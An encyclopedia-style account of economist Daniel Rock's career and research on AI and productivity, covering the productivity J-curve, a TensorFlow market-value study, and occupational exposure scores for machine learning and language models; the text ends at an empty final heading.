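# Daniel Rock: career and work on the economics of artificial intelligence

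## From trading to MIT and Wharton, 2013–2020

Daniel Rock is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes firms, jobs and productivity. He is an assistant professor of Operations, Information and Decisions at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He is known mainly for work on why official statistics misstate productivity while firms are still learning to use a new technology, and for studies that score jobs, task by task, on how much AI could change them.

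Rock took his bachelor's degree at Wharton. According to his Wharton School faculty profile, he then worked as an algorithmic trader at DRW Trading before starting graduate school at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He later said on *Justified Posteriors*, Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, that a seminar in 2013, in his first year as a doctoral student, turned him towards AI. The speaker, John Leonard of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said that cars able to drive themselves in all sorts of conditions were decades away. Other experts expected them in five to ten years. Rock thought that if such able people disagreed so widely, there had to be something worth studying. His econometrics courses also overlapped enough with the mathematics inside AI models for him to follow the technical side.

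Erik Brynjolfsson's research group, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, hosted the seminar, and Brynjolfsson became Rock's adviser. He was among the first researchers to measure how much information technology adds to productivity, and how much of that gain depends on the way a company organises itself (Stanford HAI, *Erik Brynjolfsson to Join Stanford Faculty*, 2020). General readers also know him for *The Second Machine Age*, written with Andrew McAfee.

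Rock received a master's degree in 2016 and a PhD from the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2019. He stayed at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy as a postdoctoral associate and joined the Wharton faculty in autumn 2020, according to the Initiative's *Daniel Rock*. Brynjolfsson left MIT that summer to head a new Digital Economy Lab at Stanford. Christie Ko, a former associate director of the MIT group, joined him in leading the lab, according to The Stanford Daily's *Digital Economy Lab to join Stanford HAI Institute* (2020). The move helps explain why the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future's *Daniel Rock* lists Rock as a Digital Fellow of both the MIT and Stanford groups.

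### The dissertation

Rock's 2019 dissertation, *Essays on information technology, intangible capital, and the economics of artificial intelligence*, uses the concepts of general-purpose technology and intangible capital. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Besides buying equipment, a firm that adopts one has to redesign processes, retrain staff and develop new products. This work builds intangible capital, which consists of lasting assets without physical form, such as business processes, skills and know-how, most of which official statistics miss.

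Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Economists often write output as Y = A·K^α·L^β, where K is capital, L is labour, α and β measure how strongly output responds to each, and A is TFP. Because economists calculate A from output and the measured inputs, any capital they fail to measure distorts it.

The dissertation consists of four essays. "Engineering Value", by Rock alone, examines how companies profit from what their employees know. "The Productivity J-Curve", with Brynjolfsson and the economist Chad Syverson, explains how uncounted intangible investment makes measured productivity growth first too low and later too high. "Machine Learning and Occupational Change", with Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, scores work tasks by how well machine learning could do them.

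The last essay, written with Seth Benzell and Guillermo Lagarda, is about the long decline of routine work in the United States. The three combined LinkedIn résumés with government employment surveys and company accounts for 2000 to 2016. They found that the largest part of the shift came from faster growth at firms that already employed mostly non-routine workers, and a smaller part from firms changing their own mix of jobs. Firms had also changed that mix less and less often since 2000.

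### Which tasks suit machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve at a task through experience. Earlier automation required someone to write down the rules, so it was limited to work that people could explain. Machine learning infers the rules from examples, so it can be applied to tasks that people perform without being able to say how. This gave reason to expect that it would affect a different set of jobs, and in 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell published a checklist for identifying them. The checklist had 21 criteria, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Mitchell taught.

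In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) extended the checklist to 23 statements and applied it to the whole American economy. They used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET links each task to broader work activities that many occupations share, and the team scored the 2,069 activities instead of every task. Raters on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, marked each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten people scored each activity, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. One criterion was whether the actions and results of a task can be measured well enough for a machine to learn the link between them. A need for extensive physical activity counted against a task.

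The activity scores were then used to score 18,156 tasks, and the task scores were combined into scores for 964 occupations. Each occupation's score, called its suitability for machine learning (SML), measures how well its tasks fit the machine learning of that time.

Occupations differed little in their scores, which averaged 3.47 with a standard deviation of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 for individual tasks. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest at 3.90, just ahead of morticians. Massage therapists scored lowest at 2.78, below animal scientists and archaeologists. Economists scored 3.46, almost exactly the mean. Averages bunch together like this when nearly every job mixes suitable and unsuitable tasks. The paper's main finding is that most occupations contained at least some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them.

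Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that the debate should shift from eliminating jobs to redesigning them. Suppose a job combines two tasks that are both necessary to the product, one that a machine could do for almost nothing and one that only a person can do. Until someone separates the tasks and reorganizes the job, the worker keeps spending hours on the first task, and the firm forgoes the extra human work those hours could have yielded.

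The scores were also almost unrelated to pay, with a correlation of −0.14 with an occupation's wage rank. This suggested that machine learning might not repeat the pattern of earlier computerisation, which widened inequality by automating routine office work.

The paper's headline finding shows how tasks within occupations are spread around percentile cut-offs, and half of all tasks lie above the fiftieth percentile whatever machines can do. This supports the claim that suitable tasks are scattered across the economy, but it doesn't show how many tasks a machine could take over. The amount of variation within jobs is also uncertain, because the paper reports a typical spread of task scores within an occupation of 0.596, which is hard to reconcile with a spread of 0.31 across all tasks. The scores cover only near-term technical feasibility and leave out cost, law and custom. Rock has since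 described the exercise as one about supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, and his later scores for language models look very different.

### TensorFlow and the value of firms

In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) looked for conditions under which an employer also gains when a worker learns a valuable skill. In a perfectly competitive labour market, the worker would collect the skill's whole value in wages. Rock's test case was TensorFlow, Google's software for building deep neural networks, the layered models behind most of that decade's progress in AI. Google made it free and open-source on 9 November 2015. Hardly anyone outside the company expected it to give away technology so close to its core business, so other firms had not adjusted in advance. Rock could therefore treat the release as a natural experiment.

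His model begins with the worker. Learning the skill costs a person of ability θ an amount 1/θ, so that abler people learn more cheaply. A person learns it if the extra wage exceeds that cost, and the person who is just indifferent has ability θ*, where

w(with skill) − w(without) = 1/θ*.

Good free software makes a skill easier to learn. The threshold θ* falls, so more people learn the skill, and employers can expect specialists to be less scarce in future.

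A company may have already paid for data, systems and redesigned processes that only AI specialists can use, expecting specialists to remain expensive. If specialists become plentiful, the assets will deliver the same services at a lower running cost, so investors will pay more for the company today. Rock likens this to refinancing. A company that never made the investments doesn't gain in this way, because it still faces the full cost of building the assets. The gain also depends on the assets being hard to copy, because otherwise competitors would build their own and compete it away.

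These assets rarely appear in company accounts. Rock inferred them from each firm's employees, reasoning that a firm employing people with AI skills probably owns something for them to work on. LinkedIn gave him access to over 180 million job records and over 52 million records of skills listed by members. He added up the skills by firm and quarter and matched them to the financial results of publicly traded companies, excluding Google, from 2014 to 2017. He used government employment surveys to correct for occupations underrepresented on LinkedIn. People exaggerate their skills online and, more often, omit them, so he treats the totals as relative indices, not counts.

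The design is a difference-in-differences comparison. It takes the change in market value at firms with AI skills, before and after the release, and subtracts the change at firms without them, so that anything lifting all firms alike drops out. In simplified form Rock estimated

market value = a·assets + b·human capital + c·AI + d·(AI × after release) + firm effect + quarter effect + error,

where human capital is the staff's total years of education. The firm effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about a company, and the quarter effect absorbs the general state of the market. The coefficient d is the extra value that AI skills carried once TensorFlow was out. It measures a causal effect only if the two groups of firms would otherwise have moved in parallel.

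In the version in Rock's doctoral thesis, firms employing people with AI skills gained about 4–7% in market value relative to firms without them, according to MIT Sloan's list of doctoral theses, *Information Technology*. The 2022 paper gives the gain in dollars, with each 1% more AI skills adding between $7.2 million and $11.2 million of value. A further test compared each AI-using firm with a weighted blend of non-users that had moved similarly before the release. In that test, the gain was about $1.6 billion for the average firm with any AI skills and about $14.3 billion for the 60 firms already using deep learning.

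The gains were heavily concentrated in the firms with the most AI skills. When Rock dropped the top fifth, the estimate with the fullest set of skill controls fell from $1.12 billion to $306 million per doubling of AI skills and was significant only at the 10% level. The parallel-trends assumption is also weakest for those top firms. Rock acknowledges in the abstract on the Wharton School page that their market value was already rising before TensorFlow's release, so part of the apparent TensorFlow effect may be the continuing rise of a few large technology companies.

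The data are quarterly, so other news about AI in the same three months could have contributed to the effect. Rock accepts this, but his argument requires only that interest in deep learning surged in late 2015, whatever the cause. LinkedIn profiles, Google searches and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub all show that surge.

Rock found no statistically significant relationship between AI skills and revenue productivity when he regressed revenue and value added on assets, human capital and skills, leaving total factor productivity in the residual. This suits his theory, as does the finding that related skills such as data science mostly did not rise in value, which they should have done if TensorFlow had simply made firms more productive at once. But he calls the price explanation a diagnosis of exclusion, and the missing productivity gain also means that investors were paying for results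 that had not appeared by the end of 2017.

Another rival explanation was that the market was rewarding companies whose employees did work that machine learning could take over. Rock gave each firm an average SML score, weighted by how much it spent on each occupation, and found no gain at high-scoring firms around TensorFlow's release. Towards the end of 2017 they appeared to be losing value. Investors seem to have rewarded firms in 2015 for employing people who could build AI, but in 2022 for employing people whose work AI might change. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2025) found that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to generative AI rose almost 5% relative to less exposed ones in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

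Early versions of the essay reported that each additional engineer, of any kind, was associated with roughly $855,000 more market value. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (2018), Rock said that when he tried to isolate the causal effect of adding an engineer, he could not distinguish it from zero. Valuable companies employ many engineers, which may explain most of the correlation.

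### The remote-work survey

In his postdoctoral year, Rock worked on a quick survey of how the COVID-19 pandemic was changing work. His collaborators were Brynjolfsson, the MIT economist John Horton, Adam Ozimek of the freelancing platform Upwork, and two MIT colleagues, Garima Sharma and Hong-Yi Tu Ye. In April, May and July 2020, the team used Google Consumer Surveys to ask Americans a single multiple-choice question about whether they had started to work from home. *COVID-19 and Remote Work* (Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues, 2021) reports a total of 75,000 respondents in its abstract, but the three waves it describes add up to 66,279.

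Among people who had a job before the pandemic, 33.0% had switched from commuting to working at home and 15.0% had worked at home all along, so about half were now remote. Another 10.1% reported being laid off or furloughed. The switch to remote work was fast, with similar results in April and May. By July, 22% of those who had switched were commuting again.

The 15.0% is probably too high. In the 2019 census, 5.3% of workers worked from home, and the team suspected that survey respondents interpreted working from home differently, with some counting occasional days. The 33.0% who reported a change is less prone to this problem but could still be affected by it. A larger share of people switched to working from home in states with more managerial and professional workers, and in states with more jobs that two other economists, Dingel and Neiman, had used O*NET to classify as feasible to do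 at home. The share of people who already worked from home before the pandemic was a poor predictor of the switch.

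## The productivity J-curve, 2017–2026

In 2017 Rock, still a doctoral student, joined Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson, a productivity specialist at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, in trying to explain a contradiction. AI systems were matching people at more and more tasks, and share prices were soaring. Yet measured productivity growth had halved over the previous decade, and most Americans' real incomes had stagnated since the late 1990s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by an average of 2.9% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.4% a year from 2005 to 2018. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* compares this with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

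In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) weighed four explanations for the paradox. AI might never deliver what enthusiasts expected. The gains might already exist but be missing from the statistics, as when people use free apps that have no price to record. A few companies might be capturing the gains and spending heavily to take them from one another, which would leave little for the average firm or worker. Or firms might need a long time to put the technology to use.

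Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought a case could be made for each explanation for the productivity slowdown, but judged that the delay in putting AI to use had probably contributed most. Syverson had already found that unpriced digital goods and faulty price indices were probably too small a problem to explain it. AI's most impressive abilities had not yet spread widely, and firms still had to make the changes that a general-purpose technology requires. Rock described a similar delay with electricity on Benzell and Fradkin's podcast. Factories first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained only a little. The big improvement came over the next few decades, as they gave each machine its own small motor.

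The J-curve paper offered a way to test the claim that productivity gains are delayed, a claim that can otherwise excuse almost any run of poor figures. If firms spend years building intangible capital, that spending should cause a predictable error in measured productivity.

### How the error arises

Suppose a retailer moves its ordering online. Its staff write software, redesign their routines and teach customers to use the site. While they do this, they produce fewer goods for the same wages, so their productivity looks lower than it is. A few years later the same staff sell more, but the accounts list no new asset that would explain the increase, so their productivity looks higher than it is.

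In growth rates, TFP is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

measured TFP growth = g_Y − s_K·g_K − s_L·g_L

Here g stands for a growth rate, and s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Uncounted intangible capital should enter this sum twice. Output should include the intangible assets that firms produced during the year, and inputs should include the services of the assets they built earlier. Putting both in and comparing the result with the official sum gives the error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, the first public draft, take the formula over from the paradox paper. In slightly simpler notation it is

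measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (r·H/Y)·g_H − (z·I/Y)·g_I

I is the year's uncounted investment in intangible capital and z is its price, so z·I/Y is that investment as a share of measured output. H is the stock of intangible capital that firms have built, and r is what each unit of it earns in a year. The last term depends on how fast the investment grows. Investment that stays level leaves the same amount of output uncounted every year, which lowers measured productivity but not its growth rate.

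Take an economy with measured output of 100 and true TFP growth of 1% a year. Its firms hold intangible capital worth 10, which loses a tenth of its value each year and earns a fifth of it. This year they invest 3, which is 30% more than last year. The stock gains 3 and loses 1, so it grows by 20%, and it earns 2. The error is

2% × 20% − 3% × 30% = 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 percentage points,

and official statistics show growth of 0.5%.

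Years later, with output still set at 100 for simplicity, the stock has reached 40 and investment has levelled off at 6. The stock gains 6 and loses 4, so it grows by 5%, and it earns 8. The error is now

8% × 5% − 6% × 0% = +0.4 percentage points,

and official growth is 1.4%. If investment stays at 6, the stock stops growing when it reaches 60, where the yearly loss equals the new investment, and the error vanishes. True productivity grew at 1% throughout.

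The error dips below zero and then climbs above it, tracing a J. The economist Larry Summers pointed out the likeness to the J-curve in international trade, where a country's trade balance worsens after its currency falls and later improves.

### Inferring intangible capital from share prices

To use the formula, an economist needs to know how much firms have invested in things their accounts leave out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated this investment from firms' stock market values. In their model, a company's market value is the sum of its assets, each multiplied by what a unit is worth once it is in place. If the accounts listed every asset and installation cost nothing, a dollar of each asset would add one dollar of market value.

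Now suppose that a company buying computers must also train engineers to use them. The accounts list only the computers, but investors pay for the training too. A regression of market value on recorded assets will therefore find that a dollar of computers goes with more than a dollar of value. The paper calls this ratio the intangible multiplier and writes it λ/z, where λ is the value of an installed unit and z its purchase price. Whatever exceeds 1 counts as intangible capital, together with the cost of the disruption that new equipment causes. For several types of recorded capital, labelled j, the correction becomes

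true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ_j (λ_j/z_j − 1) × (z_j·I_j/Y) × (g_Ij − g_K)

where I_j is now recorded investment in, say, software. The correction is large only if the asset brings a lot of intangible capital with it, accounts for a sizeable share of output, and attracts investment that is growing faster than the capital stock as a whole.

Research and development (R&D) meets only some of these conditions. The 2018 draft finds, using records of American listed companies from 1961 to 2017, that each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with $1.00 to $1.02 of market value and each dollar of R&D capital with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on the other variables in the regression. But companies had increased R&D spending so steadily for decades that the two growth rates nearly matched, and the correction was close to zero.

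The team lacked similar company-level data for software and hardware, so it tried a range of plausible multipliers. The draft's main illustrations use $10 of market value per dollar invested, guided by a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. That study had found $11.80 per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of about $4, so the data were compatible with anything from roughly $4 to $20. Under the formula, a multiplier of 2 would give a software correction one-ninth as large as a multiplier of 10 does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains noticeable and keeps growing at lower multipliers, but its size depends heavily on a multiplier based on the earlier study.

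### What the correction changes

In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) count the intangible capital that went with computer hardware and software, and estimate that American TFP was 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. In the draft, they had estimated the 2017 gap at 22%.

Most of the gap came from software, where investment had been growing quickly since the 1990s. Hardware was further along its J-curve. In the draft, slowing hardware investment had already caused official figures to overstate growth by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016, although the official level of TFP was still 4.4% too low.

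None of this removes the slowdown after 2005. Firms were building intangible capital before then too, and at a faster pace. If the gap was 11.3% in 2004 and 15.9% thirteen years later, the correction adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in the later period. Most of the earlier gap had opened since the 1990s, so the correction adds more to the boom years than to the weak years that followed. The draft gives the full comparison:

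| Period | Measured TFP growth per year | Corrected TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.53% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.85% |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.68 points |

The correction thus raises estimated productivity in both periods but also makes the slowdown larger. This result depends on using the same multiplier throughout. If each dollar of software brought more intangible capital after 2005 than before, the later figures would need a larger correction. Had measured TFP kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American output at the end of 2017 would have been $3.46 trillion higher.

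AI could explain very little of the growth slowdown at that time. The draft compares average GDP growth of 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 with 2.17% in 2010–2017 and values the difference at $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI was only $26–39 billion in 2016, so to account for the difference, each of those dollars would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent far less on AI. The calculation also understates the investment required. By the paper's formula, uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising, so it would have had to increase by about $107 billion every year, not just average that amount.

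### Digital capital and market power

Rock worked on the missing company data in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (2020), written with Brynjolfsson and two Wharton professors who study information technology, Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt. Digital capital is the intangible capital that firms build around their computers and software. The four inferred it from the technology workers that companies employed, much as Rock had inferred AI assets from employees' skills in his TensorFlow study. They found it concentrated in a small group of "superstar" firms. According to a summary in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026), digital capital was also positively related to productivity growth.

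Superstar firms may also owe part of their value to a lack of competition. When Rock appeared on the podcast in 2025, Andrey Fradkin argued that a company's market value rises when investors expect it to have market power, which it can gain without investing in anything. He also considered endogeneity fatal to such regressions. Good management, for example, could both lead a company to buy more software and raise its value, and the regression would attribute the whole difference in value to the software. Seth Benzell gave the example of a market with room for only one social media platform, where the first company to arrive owns something valuable without any intangible investment.

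Rock conceded that the regressions do not show causation. He said they put a price on what companies own but do not predict what would happen if a company bought more software. On market power, he borrowed the economist Timothy Bresnahan's view that the ability to earn unusually high profits is itself an asset, so the disagreement is about interpretation. He added that the estimates have stayed between about $4 and $12 of market value per dollar of information technology for 20 years. That range rules out claims that intangible capital is negligible or that it makes up the whole economy. He preferred making assumptions that others can challenge to giving up on measurement.

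Rock's answer defends the regressions well as a way to value companies, but less well as a way to correct measured productivity. The J-curve arises because workers build assets instead of producing goods for sale. The first arrival in Benzell's example gave up hardly any output to plant the flag, so counting the flag's value as production would overstate the economy's output. The model avoids this problem by assuming that competition prevents firms from setting their own prices, which fits the largest technology companies badly. Still, some of the value must reflect real investment, since companies pay for training and reorganisation and would not do so without expecting a return.

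Using share prices creates another problem. In the 2018 draft, the R&D multiplier varies substantially from year to year with the level of the stock market, although companies can hardly have gained and lost know-how that fast. Rock called the market an increasingly poor guide because fewer companies are listed, and suggested also using the prices paid to acquire whole software firms.

### AI and productivity in 2025 and 2026

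In the same interview Rock placed AI in the "hard work investment stage" of the J-curve, nowhere near the stage when firms reap the returns. But he thought official statistics were understating GDP only very modestly, because most of the money was going into data centres and chips, whose prices statisticians can record. The uncounted part was work such as deciding who is responsible when a model generates made-up information, or learning how to teach students who use ChatGPT. Even if researchers stopped improving the models, he said, firms would need quite a while to put the existing ones to their best use.

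Rock saw no evidence that governments should subsidise investment in intangible capital, but he thought central banks would benefit from knowing its size, because an economy investing heavily in it could look close to recession while doing quite well.

Official productivity growth has averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle but still well below the 2.9% of 1995–2004, according to a March 2026 Bureau of Labor Statistics report cited by Bounfour and colleagues. They attribute the improvement to digital technology in services. The J-curve alone cannot show whether they are right. If firms were now making large AI investments that go uncounted, official growth should look too low, so the improvement would have to come from older technology whose benefits had begun to appear, from AI gains large enough to outweigh the understatement, or from something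 unrelated. These figures also measure output per hour, which rises when workers get more equipment even if TFP does not change.

Bounfour and colleagues' study tests the J-curve with data on listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. They regressed market value on buildings, machinery, R&D, software and organisational capital, and then corrected each country's TFP growth. They found that official US TFP growth was understated by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software alone, about twice the peak that Rock and his co-authors had found for the years after 2006. With R&D and organisational capital included, the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019. It was much smaller in the other four countries. They suggest this is partly because European and Japanese firms rely on software that American firms develop, and have been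 reluctant to undertake costly reorganisation.

On this reading, the United States was still in the first phase of the curve just before the pandemic, and its productivity lead was even larger than official figures showed. But Fradkin's objection also applies to this study. The United States is home to the largest technology platforms, so it would also stand out if the regression were picking up market power rather than intangible capital. The software data are also rough. Bounfour and colleagues lacked software figures for each company and estimated most of them by multiplying the company's total assets by the average software share in its industry. When a country's multiplier came out below 1, which would imply negative intangible investment, they replaced it with the average for all five countries. They report that setting it to 1 instead leaves their conclusions unchanged.

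More direct evidence on AI comes from American manufacturers. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson used Census Bureau data to follow businesses that adopted AI in production. Productivity fell at first, especially in older businesses, but businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived showed stronger growth over time. This pattern matches the J-curve and does not rely on share prices. However, a failed investment also begins with a fall in productivity, and the businesses it ruins drop out before the gains are measured. The data also predate the spread of large language models, which need less specialised equipment than industrial AI and are used in many more kinds of work.

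## Scoring jobs for exposure to language models, 2023–2026

Rock's best-known paper, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), examines how many kinds of work large language models (LLMs) could change. LLMs are AI systems trained on text that can write, answer questions and code. The paper scored the tasks in American occupations by how much LLMs could speed them up. Rock and his three co-authors released it in March 2023, the month OpenAI launched GPT-4, and *Science* published a revised version in 2024. The title is a pun meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the family of LLMs behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies.

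Rock was the only one of the four authors without a post at OpenAI. Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin worked there, and Sam Manning listed both OpenAI and OpenResearch as employers. Manning later became a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The team had early access to GPT-4, and the annotators it hired had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work. OpenAI sells LLMs, so it had an obvious interest in a finding that they matter to most of the workforce. However, the team published its full instructions to raters so that others could repeat the exercise.

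### The question and the scores

The team took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, the government database Rock had used for his machine-learning scores. For each task, they asked whether an LLM could at least halve the time a worker of average expertise needs, with no loss of quality. They considered quality equal if the recipient would not notice or care that an LLM had helped.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
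|---|---|---|
| E0 | No: an LLM would not halve the time, or quality would fall | Inspectors repairing faulty products |
| E1 | Yes, with an LLM alone | Computer scientists applying theory to find new uses for computers |
| E2 | Yes, but only with software built on top of the LLM | Allergists prescribing medication |

The E2 category is broad enough to include negotiating a contract. The reasoning is that each side could dictate its position and an LLM could settle the dispute, although everyone involved would have to agree to work this way.

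Human raters labelled O*NET's 2,087 broader work activities and some individual tasks, though the authors labelled the plainly physical activities. GPT-4 labelled every task, using slightly different wording that the team had adjusted to bring its answers closer to the human ones.

Each occupation then received three scores. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels, the scores are

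α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5·E2, ζ = E1 + E2.

Suppose a job has ten tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its α is 0.2, its β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its ζ is 0.6. E2 tasks get half weight in β because they require extra investment. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that he likes this middle score more than his co-authors do.

### What the ratings showed

About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use β, so "half exposed" is a loose description. A job with ten E2 tasks has a β of 0.5, as does one with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks. The results also depend heavily on the score used. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but up to 49% did when added software counted in full.

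Exposure was higher in better-paid jobs, whereas Rock's 2018 scores for machine learning had been almost unrelated to pay. None of the workers in jobs requiring the least preparation were in occupations with a β above one half, compared with 34.5% in jobs typically requiring a bachelor's degree and 26.5% in those typically requiring a master's or more. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, among them dishwashers, stonemasons and athletes. Human raters gave survey researchers, writers and interpreters the highest β scores. GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first, rating all their tasks as exposed to an LLM alone, and according to Rock, some mathematicians sent Mishkin angry emails.

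Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks when judging whether an LLM alone would be enough. But each gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22. On whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, they agreed on 82.1% of tasks, when chance would give about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. The ratings behind ζ are therefore much more reliable than those behind α.

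Eloundou and colleagues named several other weaknesses. The annotators knew LLMs well but were unfamiliar with most of the occupations they were judging. Rating broad activities also blurred differences between jobs. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants both execute financial transactions, but only the merchants do it entirely by computer. If a list of tasks describes a job poorly because it omits tacit skills or the way one task depends on another, most of the analysis fails.

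### Are LLMs a general-purpose technology?

*GPTs are GPTs* takes one of the three marks of a general-purpose technology, continued improvement, as already established for LLMs. Its evidence that they will spread widely is that most occupations have some exposed tasks, and its evidence that they lead to further inventions is the gap between E1 alone and E1 plus E2. An LLM alone could halve the time for about 15% of all tasks, and added software raises that share to 47% by the human ratings and 56% by GPT-4's. According to the version published in *Science*, 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by LLMs with simple interfaces, and just over 46% could once complementary software is included.

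Most of the potential is in E2, where firms have to build software and change how people work before they see the gains, rather than in E1, where they could buy a subscription and benefit almost at once. Those changes are the kind of uncounted investment that produces the productivity J-curve, and Rock expects the process to take a few decades. He considers confident predictions that AI will wipe out jobs premature, because the long-run effects of earlier general-purpose technologies were hard to foresee at the outset.

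The paper makes a stronger case for breadth than for further invention. Raters were to choose E2 when it was "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time a task took, so the gap reflects inventions that people close to OpenAI thought possible in 2023, whether or not anyone has built them. It doesn't show how much they would cost. Seth Benzell asked whether the gap could measure the adjustment firms face, and Rock said he didn't think so.

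Raters had to assume a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no information about the past year's events, so summarising a longer document or looking up recent facts counted as E2. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so many E2 tasks would presumably be E1 today.

### From occupations to firms

In *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (2025), Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, again including Rock, Manning and Mishkin, applied the scores to companies. They averaged the occupation scores for each firm, weighting them by the number of people it employed in each occupation, using data from the workforce analytics company Revelio Labs. Across 7,894 listed American firms, the average firm had 17% of its tasks exposed to LLMs alone, 47% with E2 tasks counted at half weight and 77% with E2 tasks counted in full.

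Firms with more technology workers and more AI skills were more exposed. Rock acknowledged that this is partly a result of the scoring, since technology workers have high scores. The method gives an accountant the same score at every company, so firms' scores differ only because of their mix of jobs. Exposure varied less between firms than between using LLMs alone and building them into company software. Rock takes this to mean that almost any company could gain by reorganising, if it knew which direction to take.

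### Exposure and automation

A task is exposed if a language model could change it, whether the worker gains or loses as a result, and Rock has objected to the slogan "If you're exposed, you're hosed." A worker may be delighted to hand over a task they hate. But an LLM that only assists may let one person do the work of ten, and the other nine then lose their jobs. The outcome depends on demand for the product and on how the labour market values the rest of the job. Rock therefore treats the scores as a measure of risk in the financial sense, where the outcome can be good or bad, and says that they were never designed to predict wages or employment. The scores also do not account for whether using an LLM would be socially or legally acceptable. For example, a model might spot a broken bone on an X-ray, but few patients would want it to deliver a serious diagnosis.

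In 2025, Rock thought that models trained to reason step by step were probably different enough to require new exposure ratings. He did not plan to produce them himself, having gone "to the well one too many times already". *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and co-authors, who gave the original instructions to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold among the models. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

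The three models are of similar age, so better models alone can't explain a spread that wide. The level of exposure evidently depends on the rater, but the ranking of jobs seems to depend on it less. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) scored British jobs with nine different LLM raters, and their rankings had an average correlation of about 0.75 with both the human and the GPT-4 scores from Rock's paper. The scores are therefore safer for comparing the exposure of different jobs than for estimating what percentage of work is exposed.

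### Two estimates of growth

Economists who put the scores into models of the whole economy have to use the percentages. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, set out the arithmetic in a simple form:

productivity gain = Σ_t ω_t·a_t·g_t

Here ω_t is task t's share of all work, a_t is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and g_t is how much more productive AI makes them. If everyone adopts AI and it raises productivity by 20% wherever it applies, the total gain is 1% when it applies to 5% of work and 10% when it applies to half.

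According to Rock, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT reached different estimates of AI's effect on productivity because they used different scores. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu used a separate, experimental score from Rock's paper, for which GPT-4 judged how far an LLM could carry out a task with no person involved. The scale runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Few tasks score near the top, and Acemoglu estimated about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The OECD used the much broader exposure scores and estimated roughly 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate adds less than 1% to productivity and the OECD's about 7%.

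Rock says he doesn't love the automation scores and isn't surprised that a narrow measure gives a small number. But adoption and the gain per task carry equal weight in the calculation, so the choice of score may not explain all of the tenfold difference. A large count of exposed tasks doesn't prove the OECD right either, because an exposed task adds nothing until someone uses AI for it.

### Do people in exposed jobs use AI?

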